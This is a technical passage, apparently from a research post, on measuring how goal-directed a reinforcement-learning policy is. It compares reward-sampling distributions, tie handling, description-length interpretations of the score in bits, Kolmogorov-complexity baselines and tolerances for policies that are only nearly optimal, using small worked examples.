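The count of bits assumes that the only way to describe a reward function is to list its entries, but a rule can be much shorter than a list. "One point whenever the taxi is in the left-hand column" rewards 100 of Taxi's 500 states and fits in a sentence. Five random states with nothing in common take 38 bits just to identify. By the sparsity standard, the five random states are the simpler goal, which seems wrong.

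Sparsity and simplicity can also coincide for a different reason, as they do in chess. Turner and colleagues mention chess, with a reward only for victory, as a case where the reward function describes the trained agent's goal fairly well. This reward is sparse in the sense that it comes only at the end of the game. The goal is simple because the rules of checkmate are short, even though a list of all the winning positions would be enormously long.

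Sparsity also depends on how the analyst writes the goal. A reward of 1 in one room and 0 elsewhere has the same optimal policies as a reward of 0 in that room and −1 elsewhere, but the first is nonzero in one state and the second in all but one. Subtracting the most common value would fix this case, but not every equivalent form. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 otherwise has the same optimal policies as 1.1 for staying in A, 1 for moving to B, −0.9 for moving back and 0 for staying in B.

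Xu and Rivera concede that some notion of compressibility could replace sparsity, and suggest using the inductive biases of the network under study, meaning the kinds of functions it learns most easily. They also think defining rewards over human concepts would be more realistic than defining them over individual states. Both changes would let "the taxi is in the left-hand column" count as simple.

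A more direct approach is to give more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit. The result depends on the description language, and universal priors, which allow every possible program, are not computable. In a small environment, however, an analyst can define a simple language for goals such as "reach this state", "avoid this region" or "visit these states in turn", and give shorter expressions more weight. Readers can then inspect the assumptions by reading the list of allowed goals.

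### Ties

Two policies that behave differently almost never have the same return when rewards are dense and drawn from a continuous distribution, but they often do when rewards are sparse, because most of an agent's actions then don't affect its return. Xu and Rivera describe an agent that can earn a high reward by passing through an intermediate state, which it can reach by two equally good paths. A tiny change to the reward on one path makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal.

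*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) distinguishes optimal policies, which do at least as well as every alternative, from uniquely optimal ones, which do strictly better. It also excludes constant reward functions, under which all policies tie. Sparse rewards can still produce ties, as the two-state example shows when exactly one of the four rewards is nonzero. There are then eight equally likely draws, one for each choice of the nonzero reward and its sign.

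| Nonzero reward | Optimal if positive | Optimal if negative |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | Settle in A | Always move, settle in B |
| Staying in B | Settle in B | Always move, settle in A |
| Moving from A to B | Always move | Always stay, settle in A |
| Moving from B to A | Always move | Always stay, settle in B |

A positive reward has one optimal policy. For example, if only the move from A to B has a reward, the agent should make that move and go straight back to make it again. A penalty has two optimal policies, because the agent can avoid it completely and then earns zero whatever else it does. If the penalty is for staying in A, the agent has to leave A, but in B it can either stay or move.

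The score now depends on how the analyst treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Always stay | Always move | Settle in A | Settle in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every tied policy fully | 2/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 12/8 |
| Share the draw equally | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 1 |
| Count only unique optima | 0 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 |
| Choose "stay" in a tie | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 1 |
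| Choose "move" in a tie | 0 | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 1 |

When several policies are optimal for the same reward function, we can count that function fully for each policy or split it equally among them. Counting it fully follows Turner and colleagues, who define an action's optimality probability as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it. Splitting it corresponds to Xu and Rivera's sampler, which picks one policy for each reward function, provided that the sampler chooses among tied policies with equal probability.

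The last two rows give the scores when the analyst lets software break ties. Many solvers choose the lowest-numbered of the tied actions, so the scores depend on how the actions are numbered. If "stay" comes first, all four policies get the same score. If "move" comes first, "always move" gets 4/8, which is three times the other policies' average of 1/6.

G compares the probabilities of drawing a policy in two different ways, so ties must be handled so that the probabilities sum to 1 over all policies. If every tied policy gets full credit for a draw, the total exceeds 1, and the excess grows with the size of the environment. Take ten states with four actions each, where every action in a state leads somewhere different. A policy uses only 10 of the 40 transitions. If the single nonzero reward is a penalty on one of the other 30, the policy earns zero, which is the best possible return. Penalties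 make up half of the draws, so every policy is optimal for at least 3/8 of all draws, including a policy chosen at random. Splitting each draw among the tied policies removes this inflation, because 786,432 policies tie for each penalty and each gets a tiny share.

Another remedy is to break the ties by replacing the zeros with tiny random rewards, as Xu and Rivera did in their Taxi experiment. They give the range as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, but the upper limit must be a misprint, since rewards of up to a billion would be far larger than the real ones. Tiny rewards give the same fractions as equal sharing in the two-state example, but they may not in larger environments, because they select among the tied policies as a dense draw would.

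### Heavy-tailed rewards

Xu and Rivera also mention getting sparse goals by drawing rewards from a high-variance distribution and perhaps discarding those below a threshold. High variance alone has no effect, because it changes only the scale. The distribution needs heavy tails, so that a few rewards are much larger than the others.

With extremely heavy tails, the largest reward determines as much of the policy as it can, and the smaller ones determine the rest. For example, if the largest is a huge penalty for staying in A, the agent must leave A, and the remaining three rewards determine whether it stays in B or leaves. By symmetry, each has probability 1/2. The fractions therefore approach those for one nonzero reward with ties shared equally: 3/8 for "always move", 2/8 for each settling policy and 1/8 for "always stay".

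The Cauchy distribution gives "always stay" 3.8%, still some way from the 12.5% in this limit. "Always stay" requires a ≥ 0.1x + 0.9b. The reward for moving, x, has only a tenth of the weight of the reward for staying, so a penalty for moving must be about ten times larger than the other rewards to dominate. If the probability that a reward's size exceeds r falls in proportion to r^−α above some minimum size, the largest reward is more than ten times the next largest with probability 10^−α. This probability is 10% for α = 1, which is roughly how the Cauchy tails behave, and 79% for α = 0.1. A report that uses heavy-tailed rewards should therefore give the exponent α.

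### Comparing every relabelling

An analyst can rig the distribution to favour any outcome the agent can reach. If the distribution puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else, "settle in B" gets a fraction of 1. Turner and colleagues faced the same problem with their claim that optimal policies tend to keep options open, because some distributions make it optimal to go straight to a dead end.

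Their solution is to consider a distribution together with all its relabellings, which keep the same rewards but change which state gets which reward. They say one action is more likely to be optimal than another "for most" distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its relabellings favour the first action as favour the second.

*The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* illustrates this with an agent that can take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If only the long run matters and the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible orders. Candy is worth the most in two of them, and waiting is optimal in the other four. In both orders where candy is best, swapping its value with either chocolate's or the hug's makes waiting optimal.

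Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping some states turns the second set into part of the first. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved in each set of options only by taking the corresponding action now. Then, for most distributions, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. The proof pairs each distribution that favours the smaller set with a relabelled one that favours the larger set. Each gets a different partner, so the distributions that favour the smaller set are never a majority.

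A broader result covers agents that care only about long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of loops rather than in any one particular state. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions over the game's states.

These results are useful for choosing a distribution because relabelling the states doesn't change the joint distribution of rewards drawn independently from one distribution. A result that holds for most relabellings of such a joint distribution must therefore hold for the joint distribution itself. When the theorem applies, an analyst can switch between uniform, normal and Cauchy state rewards without reversing the order of the two actions.

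In the two-state example, uniform transition rewards favour settling in A over always moving, while Cauchy rewards favour the reverse. So even if the relabelling idea is extended to transition rewards, neither policy can be ahead for most distributions. The theorem also ranks actions and destinations, whereas G scores whole policies. It requires an exact symmetry in the environment, which irregular randomness can easily destroy.

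Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their count treats all relabellings as equally important, although some are more likely in practice. AI designers, for example, usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to find the relabellings that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### What to fix and what to report

The analyst should choose the distribution and write it into a plan before looking at the policy's score. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on whichever distribution gives the expected answer. For dense rewards, the plan should specify the shape of the distribution and any correlations. For sparse rewards, it should specify the number of nonzero rewards, their range, the value given to everything else and the treatment of ties. Knowledge about the system's likely goals is a good reason to depart from uniform rewards,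 but the analyst should record that knowledge in the plan.

A reasonable minimum is three distributions: URS, a sparse scheme with a small fixed number of nonzero rewards, and a heavy-tailed distribution. Adding a second sparse scheme is better still, because Xu and Rivera's classifiers rated the same Taxi agents quite differently when 10% of states had rewards instead of 1%.

If the order of two policies changes from one distribution to another, the analyst should report the comparison as unresolved and not average the scores. In the two-state example, "always stay" ranks as the least goal-directed of the four policies under every distribution in the opening table, but the data do not show whether "always move" is more or less goal-directed than settling in one state.

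## Comparing with random policies and converting the score to bits

In the two-state example with normal transition rewards, "always move" is optimal for 30.4% of reward functions. That sounds like a lot, but there are only four policies, so picking one at random produces "always move" 25% of the time. With a million policies to choose from, 30.4% would be extraordinary. The goal-directedness ratio puts the two numbers together:

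G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

Here π is the policy, and URS and UPS are uniform reward sampling and uniform policy sampling. For "always move", G is 1.22.

The URS probabilities of all the policies add up to 1, so the average of G over all policies is 1. Xu and Rivera give the range of G as 0 to infinity, but in a finite environment G can't exceed the number of policies, and it reaches that number only if one policy is optimal for every reward function.

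### Ten rooms and four exits

Suppose an environment has ten rooms and four exits, A, B, C and D. Each room has four doors, one to each exit. The agent starts in one of the rooms, goes through a door and stays at that exit for good. A policy picks one door in each room, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies, and UPS gives each a probability of 4^-10.

Suppose first that only the exits have rewards, drawn independently from one continuous distribution. The best exit is then the same from every room, so the optimal policy sends all ten rooms to it. Each of the four policies that do this has a fraction of 1/4, and

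G = (1/4)/4^-10 = 4^9 = 262,144.

All the other policies have G = 0, even one that sends nine rooms to A and the tenth to B.

If the rewards are instead assigned to the 40 doors, the best door in one room is independent of the best door in another, so every policy is optimal with probability 4^-10 and has G = 1. Sending all ten rooms to A is no longer evidence of goal-directedness, because ten unrelated preferences explain it as well as they explain any other choice of doors.

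Rewards on both doors and exits give scores in between. Suppose there are only two exits, each door and each exit has its own reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent gets the sum. In each room, the agent chooses A if the reward for A's door minus the reward for B's is larger than the reward for exit B minus the reward for exit A. The ten door differences and one exit difference are eleven independent numbers from the same distribution. All ten rooms lead to A when the exit difference is the smallest, which has probability 1/11, against 1/1,024 under UPS, so G = 93. If one particular room leads to B instead, G falls to 9.3. If five particular rooms lead to A and five to B, G is 0.37.

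UPS also has a weakness, because it counts duplicate actions separately. If every room in the example with four exits and rewards only on the exits gets a second door to exit A, random policies end up at A more often. Sending all ten rooms to A then has G = 2,384, while sending them all to B has G = 2.4 million, although the two policies are equally goal-directed. Merging duplicate actions first removes this distortion too.

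### Bits saved

Ratios in the hundreds of thousands are awkward to read, and taking logarithms gives them a useful meaning. If a sender and a receiver agree on a probability for every policy, the best code gives a policy of probability p a message of about −log₂ p bits. A policy with probability 1/8 takes three bits, for example. The logarithm of G is the difference between two such lengths:

log₂ G(π) = [−log₂ P(π | UPS)] − [−log₂ P(π | URS)]

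The first bracket is the number of bits needed to list the policy's actions, which is two per room or 20 in all. The second is the number needed to describe the policy through the rewards that make it optimal. With rewards on the exits, "all rooms to A" takes two bits, since the sender only has to identify one of four exits, and the saving is 18 bits. With rewards on the doors, both descriptions take 20 bits and the saving is zero.

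The receiver must already know the environment, the discount factor and the reward distribution, and must be able to work out an optimal policy. None of this counts towards the length of the message.

The reward-based message doesn't have to identify a particular reward function. Suppose each exit's reward is a whole number from 0 to 255. Writing down all four rewards takes 32 bits, which is more than the list of doors. But about a quarter of all the possible reward functions lead to the same policy, "all rooms to A", and their probabilities add up. In general,

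P(π | URS) = Σ P(R) · P(π | R) ≥ P(R*) · P(π | R*)

where the sum runs over all reward functions R, and R* is any one of them. Adding up the reward functions therefore never costs more than naming one of them and then, if several policies tie for it, saying which one is meant.

When rewards are continuous, no finite message can state a reward function exactly, because real numbers have infinitely many digits. The receiver only needs enough digits to determine which policy's cone the reward function falls in. A cone that holds a quarter of the probability takes two bits to specify, and one that holds a millionth takes about 20.

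In the two-state example with normal transition rewards and γ = 0.9, a plain list of actions takes two bits.

| Policy | Fraction | Bits through rewards | Saving (log₂ G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 33.6% | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Settle in B | 33.6% | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Always move | 30.4% | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Always stay | 2.4% | 5.40 | −3.40 |

"Always stay" takes more bits to describe through rewards than as a list of actions, because the rewards must be quite precise to make it optimal. On average, describing a policy through rewards takes 0.29 fewer bits than listing its actions if the policy is drawn by URS, and 0.57 more if it is drawn by UPS. In general, the reward description never takes more bits on average for policies drawn by URS, and never takes fewer for policies drawn by UPS.

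Savings this small are only theoretical for a single policy, since a message has a whole number of bits. The best code for one two-state policy at a time averages 1.99 bits under URS, which is hardly shorter than the list. The sender would have to encode many policies in one long message to save close to 0.29 bits per policy.

A policy with a fraction of zero has log₂ G = −∞, because the reward code has no message for it. To get finite numbers, an analyst can start the description with one bit that indicates which of the two codes follows. The result is at most one bit longer than the description from whichever code is shorter.

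### How surprising is a saving?

Because G averages 1 under UPS, at most one random policy in 2^b can save b bits or more. This gives the score a statistical meaning even without the coding interpretation. In the rooms-and-exits example, four of the 1,048,576 policies save 18 bits. That is one in 262,144, or 2^18, which equals the limit.

The guarantee assumes a reward distribution fixed in advance, so someone who tries eight distributions and reports the highest score should subtract log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The guarantee also concerns only random lists of actions. A saving of 18 bits is strong evidence against UPS, but some process that is neither UPS nor reward-based may have produced the policy.

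Scores from environments of different sizes are hard to compare. Sending every room to the same exit saves 18 bits with ten rooms and 198 bits with 100, though the behaviour in the larger environment is no more purposeful in any obvious sense. A report should therefore give the saving alongside the length of the plain list, as in 18 bits out of 20 or 198 out of 200.

### Agents and devices

A thermostat follows a simple rule, and so does a robot that turns right whenever it meets a wall. UPS gives these rules no more probability than a jumble of unrelated actions, so it is a crude model of behaviour without goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a richer one. They look at a sequence of observed actions and calculate its probability in two ways:

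M_d(actions | observations) = Σ w_d · d(actions | observations)

M_g(actions | observations) = Σ w_u · π_u(actions | observations)

In the first formula, each device d is a rule that turns past inputs and outputs into probabilities for the next output. In the second, π_u is a nearly optimal policy for a utility function u. In each formula, the weights w are prior probabilities that add up to 1. If we start from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d).

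The ratio M_g/M_d serves the same purpose as G. It equals G if the devices are all the deterministic policies with equal weights, the agents are exactly optimal for rewards drawn by URS, and the observer sees the action in every state. Usually the observer doesn't see all these actions, and Orseau and colleagues then score only what the system did, whereas G also counts the actions the system would take in states it never visits.

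Their agents make mistakes at some unknown rate, and the formula averages over all rates from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four actions and exactly one is best at each step. If the system takes the best action in T⁺ out of T steps, then

π_u = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Ten best actions in a row have a probability of 1/11, or 3.5 bits, compared with 20 bits for a plain list. One mistake raises the cost to 8.4 bits.

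Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The devices reacted to the kind of cell ahead and the direction of the last move, which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10^14 deterministic rules. The table shows their results converted from natural logarithms to bits, along with the length of a plain list of the moves at two bits per step.

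| Path | Plain list | As a device | As an agent | Agent's saving over the list | Agent's saving over devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26.0 | 54.1 | −4.1 | −28.1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 132 | 120.5 | 103.9 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 200 | 204.3 | 207.9 | −7.9 | −3.6 |

The route to the blue balloon was far from perfect, since 36 steps would have been enough, but it still looks like the work of an agent. The agent description saves 28.1 bits compared with the list but only 16.6 bits compared with the devices, because a mechanical rule also captures some of the regularity in the path. Under G with a UPS baseline, all 28.1 bits would count toward the goal. The choice of baseline matters more clearly for running in circles, which looks only slightly unlike an agent when compared with the list, although the device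 description is 28 bits shorter than the agent description.

The choice of goals matters as much as the choice of devices. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With one fixed goal, describing the path took 133 bits if it came from an agent and 93 if it came from a device. When the agent was allowed to switch goals for a small penalty in probability, the agent description fell to 44 bits. URS draws one reward function and keeps it, so G can likewise miss goal-directedness in a system that switches goals.

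### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, compares program lengths instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, defines the agency of a policy π as

g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

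where the minimum covers all policies π′ that get at least as much expected utility as π. U is a utility function over histories of actions and observations. M is a universal computer, and it determines the agent's prior over environments, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs (a Solomonoff prior).

For a given goal and prior, take the length in bits of the shortest program that does at least as well as π, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The score g is the largest such difference over all goals and priors (strictly, the supremum). It is high when some goal is easy to state but no short program achieves it as well as π does.

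This deals with the problem that every policy is optimal for some utility function. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does takes about as many bits to describe as π itself, so the difference between the two description lengths is around zero.

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the score is infinite for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. A computable policy scores at most about K(π), which suggests reading g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the universal computer used to measure description lengths changes g by at most a constant.

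G adds up all the goals for which a policy is optimal, while g uses the single most favourable one. Kosoy also gives a variant that is closer to G:

g″(π) = log E[ 1 / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) ]

The expectation E is over random goals and priors, and Pr is the probability for a random policy π′. Kosoy draws the goals and policies from Solomonoff priors, but one could instead use URS for the goals and UPS for the policies. If π is then the only optimal policy for some reward function, the reciprocal of Pr is the number of policies, which is also what that reward function contributes to G. If π is not optimal, the reciprocal is at least 1, whereas the contribution to G is 0. This version of g″ is therefore never below log₂ G and never negative.

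The difference is large in the rooms-and-exits example, where the rewards are on the exits and each room is equally likely to be the starting point. "All rooms to A" still gets 18 bits. Sending nine rooms to A and one to B gets between 13 and 14 bits, although its G is 0. Kosoy leaves open whether g and the two variants in the post are equal up to a constant.

### A baseline that already contains planners

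UPS knows nothing about regularities, and the devices on the grid know only a few. The natural next step is a baseline that includes every regularity a program can produce. This universal prior gives a policy the probability

m(π) = Σ 2^−|p|

where the sum covers all programs p that output π, and |p| is the program's length in bits. As MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* explains, m(π) is the chance that a stream of random bits begins with such a program. Changing the universal computer changes it by at most a constant factor.

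Against this baseline, reward-based descriptions can save almost nothing in the long run. To see why, write a program s that carries out URS: it reads random bits, turns them into a reward function, works out an optimal policy and prints it. A random stream begins with s with probability 2^−|s|, and the bits that follow then supply the random rewards. Therefore

m(π) ≥ 2^−|s| · P(π | URS), and so log₂ [P(π | URS) / m(π)] ≤ |s|.

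The limit |s| is the same for every policy, however purposeful. Describing a policy through rewards saves at most the length of one fixed program, because the planner is one of the mechanisms in the baseline.

This property is called domination. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures* describes it for sequences of observations, where the universal prior dominates every prior in a very broad class up to a constant factor. A similar bound therefore applies to agents whose behaviour depends on a growing history.

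The coding theorem states the same limit in terms of single programs. The sum m(π) is at least as large as its largest term, 2^−K(π), and Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* credits Leonid Levin with the 1974 converse, that the sum exceeds this term by at most a constant factor. *The Coding Theorem* outlines a proof that runs all programs in parallel, keeps a running lower estimate of each output's probability, and assigns the output a new, shorter codeword whenever its estimate passes a threshold. Adding up all the programs for a policy therefore saves at most a constant number of bits compared with naming the shortest. Under URS, summing can save far more. For example, it shortened the description of "all rooms to A" from 32 bits to two.

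The bound depends on three conditions:

- A program must be able to carry out the whole sampling procedure, including the reward distribution, the planning and the treatment of ties. Finite environments with rational probabilities and a rational discount factor meet this condition. Continuous rewards are no obstacle, because the program can stop reading digits as soon as it knows which policy is optimal, and with probability 1 this takes finitely many digits.

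- The baseline must have access to the environment, or else |s| has to include a description of it. Suppose someone shuffles the door numbers separately in each room. "All rooms to A" then looks like a random list of numbers, and a program without the map can do little better than store all 20 bits. A program with the map can simply look for the door to A.

- The score has to be large compared with |s|. A program that samples rewards and plans takes hundreds of bits at least, while no policy in the rooms-and-exits example can save more than 20 over the list. For ten rooms, the bound is true and useless. It starts to matter as the number of rooms grows, because the saving over a plain list is 2n − 2 bits for n rooms and has no upper limit, while |s| stays the same.

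Orseau and colleagues noticed the same difficulty. Under a Solomonoff prior, the devices include an interpreter for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter. They suggest a speed prior, which also penalises programs for long running times. But this penalises devices for the time they spend planning and doesn't penalise agents for theirs, so everything may start to look like an agent instead. To correct this, they suggest penalising agents by twice the length of their utility function. That may work, but the factor of two is only an example, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

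The bound also limits Kosoy's g in a small, known environment, because g has a program-length baseline too. For any goal U, a fixed planning program can output a policy that is optimal for U and so does at least as well as π. This policy's complexity is at most K(U) plus the length of the planner, so the difference in Kosoy's formula never exceeds that length for any goal. In the rooms-and-exits example, neither a policy that always goes to A nor a random list of doors would score above that length.

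This doesn't apply to the original definition, because its agents don't know their environment and have to plan under a Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute exactly. No computable planner is optimal for every goal, so the first condition fails. As a result, AIXI can have an infinite score, and some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores.

A commenter on the post pointed out that this may not be enough. A program that approximates AIXI for a given goal can be short, because it needs only a general algorithm, the goal and a number that sets how long to compute. That number can be extremely large and still have a short description if the program generates it with a fast-growing function. The result could be a powerful optimiser with a low score. The argument is heuristic and assumes that the approximation does at least as well as the alternatives. Kosoy accepted the point,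 called the present measure a toy model and expects a realistic version to take computing time into account.

A good baseline for computing G is rich enough to account for habits and reflexes but doesn't have a planner built in. A device class like the one Orseau and colleagues used, with rules that react only to the immediate surroundings, is a sensible choice.

### Chained baselines

Xu and Rivera raise a more practical worry about UPS, which is that it may be too easy to beat. If G is 262,144, their classifier should return a probability of 0.999996, and a tiny error in it changes the score enormously. Their solution is to put another distribution in the middle and multiply two smaller ratios. With uniform sparsity sampling (USS), this gives

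P(π | USS)/P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS)/P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS)]

The two parts add together when expressed in bits. The table shows both for the two-state example, with transition rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | URS over UPS | USS over URS | USS over UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | −3.1 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| Always move | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Each settling policy | 0.44 | −0.14 | 0.31 |

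The "always stay" policy gains a bit from USS over URS, but its total score is still far below zero, so the USS-over-URS part alone is not a reliable measure of goal-directedness.

A chain works only if the middle distribution gives the policy a positive probability. In the rooms-and-exits example, USS applied to the four exits can draw a single penalty for exit D and no other rewards. Any policy that avoids D is then optimal, including one that scatters the rooms over A, B and C. USS can produce this policy, and USS over UPS gives it a score of −0.85 bits. URS, the middle distribution, never produces it, so the chain multiplies infinity by zero. Using a classifier would hide the problem, because it would return a large but finite number for one link and a small number for the other.

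Xu and Rivera suggest two other middle distributions. Uniform trajectory sampling starts from a randomly chosen path and draws a reward function that makes the path optimal. Uniform value sampling gives each state a random value (the best return available from it) between −1 and 1, draws a reward function consistent with those values, and takes an optimal policy for it. Once the values are known, finding the optimal policy is easy.

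However, there are many ways to draw a consistent reward function. In each state, at least one action must achieve the state's value, and none may exceed it. If the analyst picks one action uniformly at random to achieve the value and makes all the others worse, the optimal policy is a random list of actions, one for each state. Uniform value sampling is then identical to UPS, and the extra link in the chain adds zero bits. Anyone who uses uniform value sampling needs to specify how the rewards are drawn and check that the resulting policies lie between the two ends of the chain.

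## Allowing for policies that are only nearly optimal

In the rooms-and-exits example, the policy that sends all ten rooms to exit A saves 18 bits, but if it sends one room to exit B instead, the fraction drops to zero, the same as for nearly all randomly chosen policies. Real agents often make mistakes, so Xu and Rivera argue that being almost optimal for many reward functions should also count towards goal-directedness. To apply this, an analyst has to define how close to optimal a policy must be.

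### Measuring the shortfall

In the first version of the measure, the sampler drew a number m between 0 and 100 for each reward function, with high numbers more likely, and picked a policy whose expected return was m% of the best possible. One way to get such a policy is early stopping, which means training an agent on the reward function and halting before it has finished learning.

Xu and Rivera replace the percentage with a distance. They draw a number ε between 0 and 1 and pick a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Their summary of the procedure, however, calls for an ε-greedy policy, where ε is instead the probability of taking a random action rather than the optimal one. Neither version specifies the distribution of m or ε, so two analysts could follow the same instructions and get different scores. In larger environments, Xu and Rivera use trained policies instead.

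Defining "nearly optimal" as a percentage of the best return fails when returns can be negative. In the two-state example with rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, "settle in A" has the best return, 5.8, and "always stay" returns 4.0, which is 69% of the best. Adding 1 to both rewards adds 10 to every return, so "always stay" now earns 89% of the best, although the gap between the two policies is unchanged. Subtracting 1 instead gives returns of −4.2 and −6.0, so "always stay" earns 143% of the best return despite being worse. When uniform reward sampling (URS) draws the two rewards between −1 and 1, the best return is negative 26% of the time.

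Allowing a policy to fall short of the best return by a fixed amount works with negative returns, but the result depends on the scale of the rewards. "Always stay" falls short by 4.5 times the difference between the two rewards. If the permitted loss is 0.5, it is nearly optimal for 10.8% of the reward functions drawn by URS. Doubling the range of the rewards lowers this share to 5.5%. Raising γ to 0.99 instead makes returns about ten times larger and lowers the share to 1.0%.

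Dividing the loss by the range of possible returns solves both problems:

shortfall = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return)

The shortfall is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged. The same normalisation appears in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which compares how difficult different environments are, and in *STARC* (2023), which compares reward functions. *STARC* finds the worst policy by reversing the sign of every reward and solving for the best policy, so computing the shortfall requires solving for two policies for each reward function instead of one. If all policies have the same return, the formula divides zero by zero, and *STARC* sets the result to zero.

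Normalising can penalise a policy for a mistake that barely matters. When A and B have almost equal rewards, "always stay" loses almost nothing, so it counts as nearly optimal under a fixed distance. Its shortfall stays the same, however, because the gap between the best and worst policies shrinks in proportion to the loss. An analyst who wants to ignore mistakes when little is at stake can instead divide the loss by the average gap over all reward functions, which is 6 in the two-state example under URS. With a tolerance of 0.1, "always stay" is then nearly optimal for 12.9% of reward functions. The average gap must be finite, which rules out Cauchy rewards.

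### A tolerance that reverses the ranking

In the two-state example with state rewards and a uniform starting state, the visits of "always stay" and "always move" lie midway between those of the two settling policies, so both get a return halfway between the best and the worst and a shortfall of 0.5, whatever the rewards are. "Settle in A" has a shortfall of 0 when A has the higher reward and 1 when B does.

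| Tolerance | Settle in A | Settle in B | Always stay | Always move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.49, the settling policies look goal-directed and the two policies that are never optimal do not. At 0.5 the order reverses, and those two count as nearly optimal for every reward function.

Dividing each share by the average share over all policies compares it with chance. With no tolerance and no ties, the average is one divided by the number of policies, so this gives the ordinary goal-directedness ratio G. When the tolerance is below 0.5, the ratio is 2 for the settling policies and 0 for the others. At 0.5, the average share is 3/4, and the ratios become 0.67 and 1.33.

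A tolerance of 0.5 is uninformative in any environment if the reward distribution is symmetric, as it is under URS. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a shortfall of x becomes 1 − x. The two reward functions are equally likely, and any policy is within 0.5 of the best for at least one of them. Every policy, however aimless, therefore has a share of at least one half. The share exceeds one half only if the shortfall is sometimes exactly 0.5, as it always is for "always stay".

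An agent that flips a coin at every step in the two-state example also spends half its time in each state, so its shortfall is 0.5 too. The tolerance has to be below 0.5, or behaviour that ignores the rewards will get a high score.

How well random behaviour does depends on the reward function. In the rooms-and-exits example, if one exit has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, an agent that picks doors at random gets a quarter of the best return, so its shortfall is 0.75. If one exit has a penalty of 1 and the others have 0, the agent avoids the penalty three times out of four, so its shortfall is only 0.25. A tolerance of 0.3 would reject random behaviour in the first case but accept it in the second. Especially for sparse rewards, the analyst should calculate the shortfall of random behaviour for each reward function and set the tolerance as a fraction of it.

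The starting state also matters. "Always stay" has an average shortfall of 0.5 because it is optimal from the better state and the worst possible policy from the other. If a policy must be within the tolerance from every starting state, "always stay" fails at any tolerance below 1. "Always move" has shortfalls of 0.53 from the better state and 0.47 from the worse one, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.53.

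### What a small tolerance does to the score

Smaller tolerances change the scores a great deal in the rooms-and-exits example, but they don't reverse the ranking. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the ten rooms and the four exit rewards are independent uniform draws. If a policy leads from nine rooms to A and from one to B, it loses at most a tenth of the gap between best and worst whenever A is the best exit. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore raises that policy's share from 0 to 27.8%, close to the 30% for a policy that leads from every room to A.

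The tolerance also makes random policies nearly optimal for more reward functions. At a tolerance of 0.1, an average of about 4,100 of the 1,048,576 policies are nearly optimal for each reward function, compared with one at zero tolerance. The table therefore gives the logarithm, in bits, of the ratio of each policy's share to the average share.

| Tolerance | Average share | All ten to A | Nine to A, one to B | Five to A, five to B |
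|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 18.0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 0.001 | 0.0006% | 15.4 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 11.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.11% | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39% | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The consistent policy's score falls by almost 12 bits between the first row and the last, because being nearly optimal is much less distinctive when thousands of policies are. At a tolerance of 0.1, the measure barely distinguishes the consistent policy from the one with a stray room. The policy that splits the rooms evenly has a fraction of zero at zero tolerance but a positive score in every other row, because under some reward functions A and B are almost equally good and both better than the other exits.

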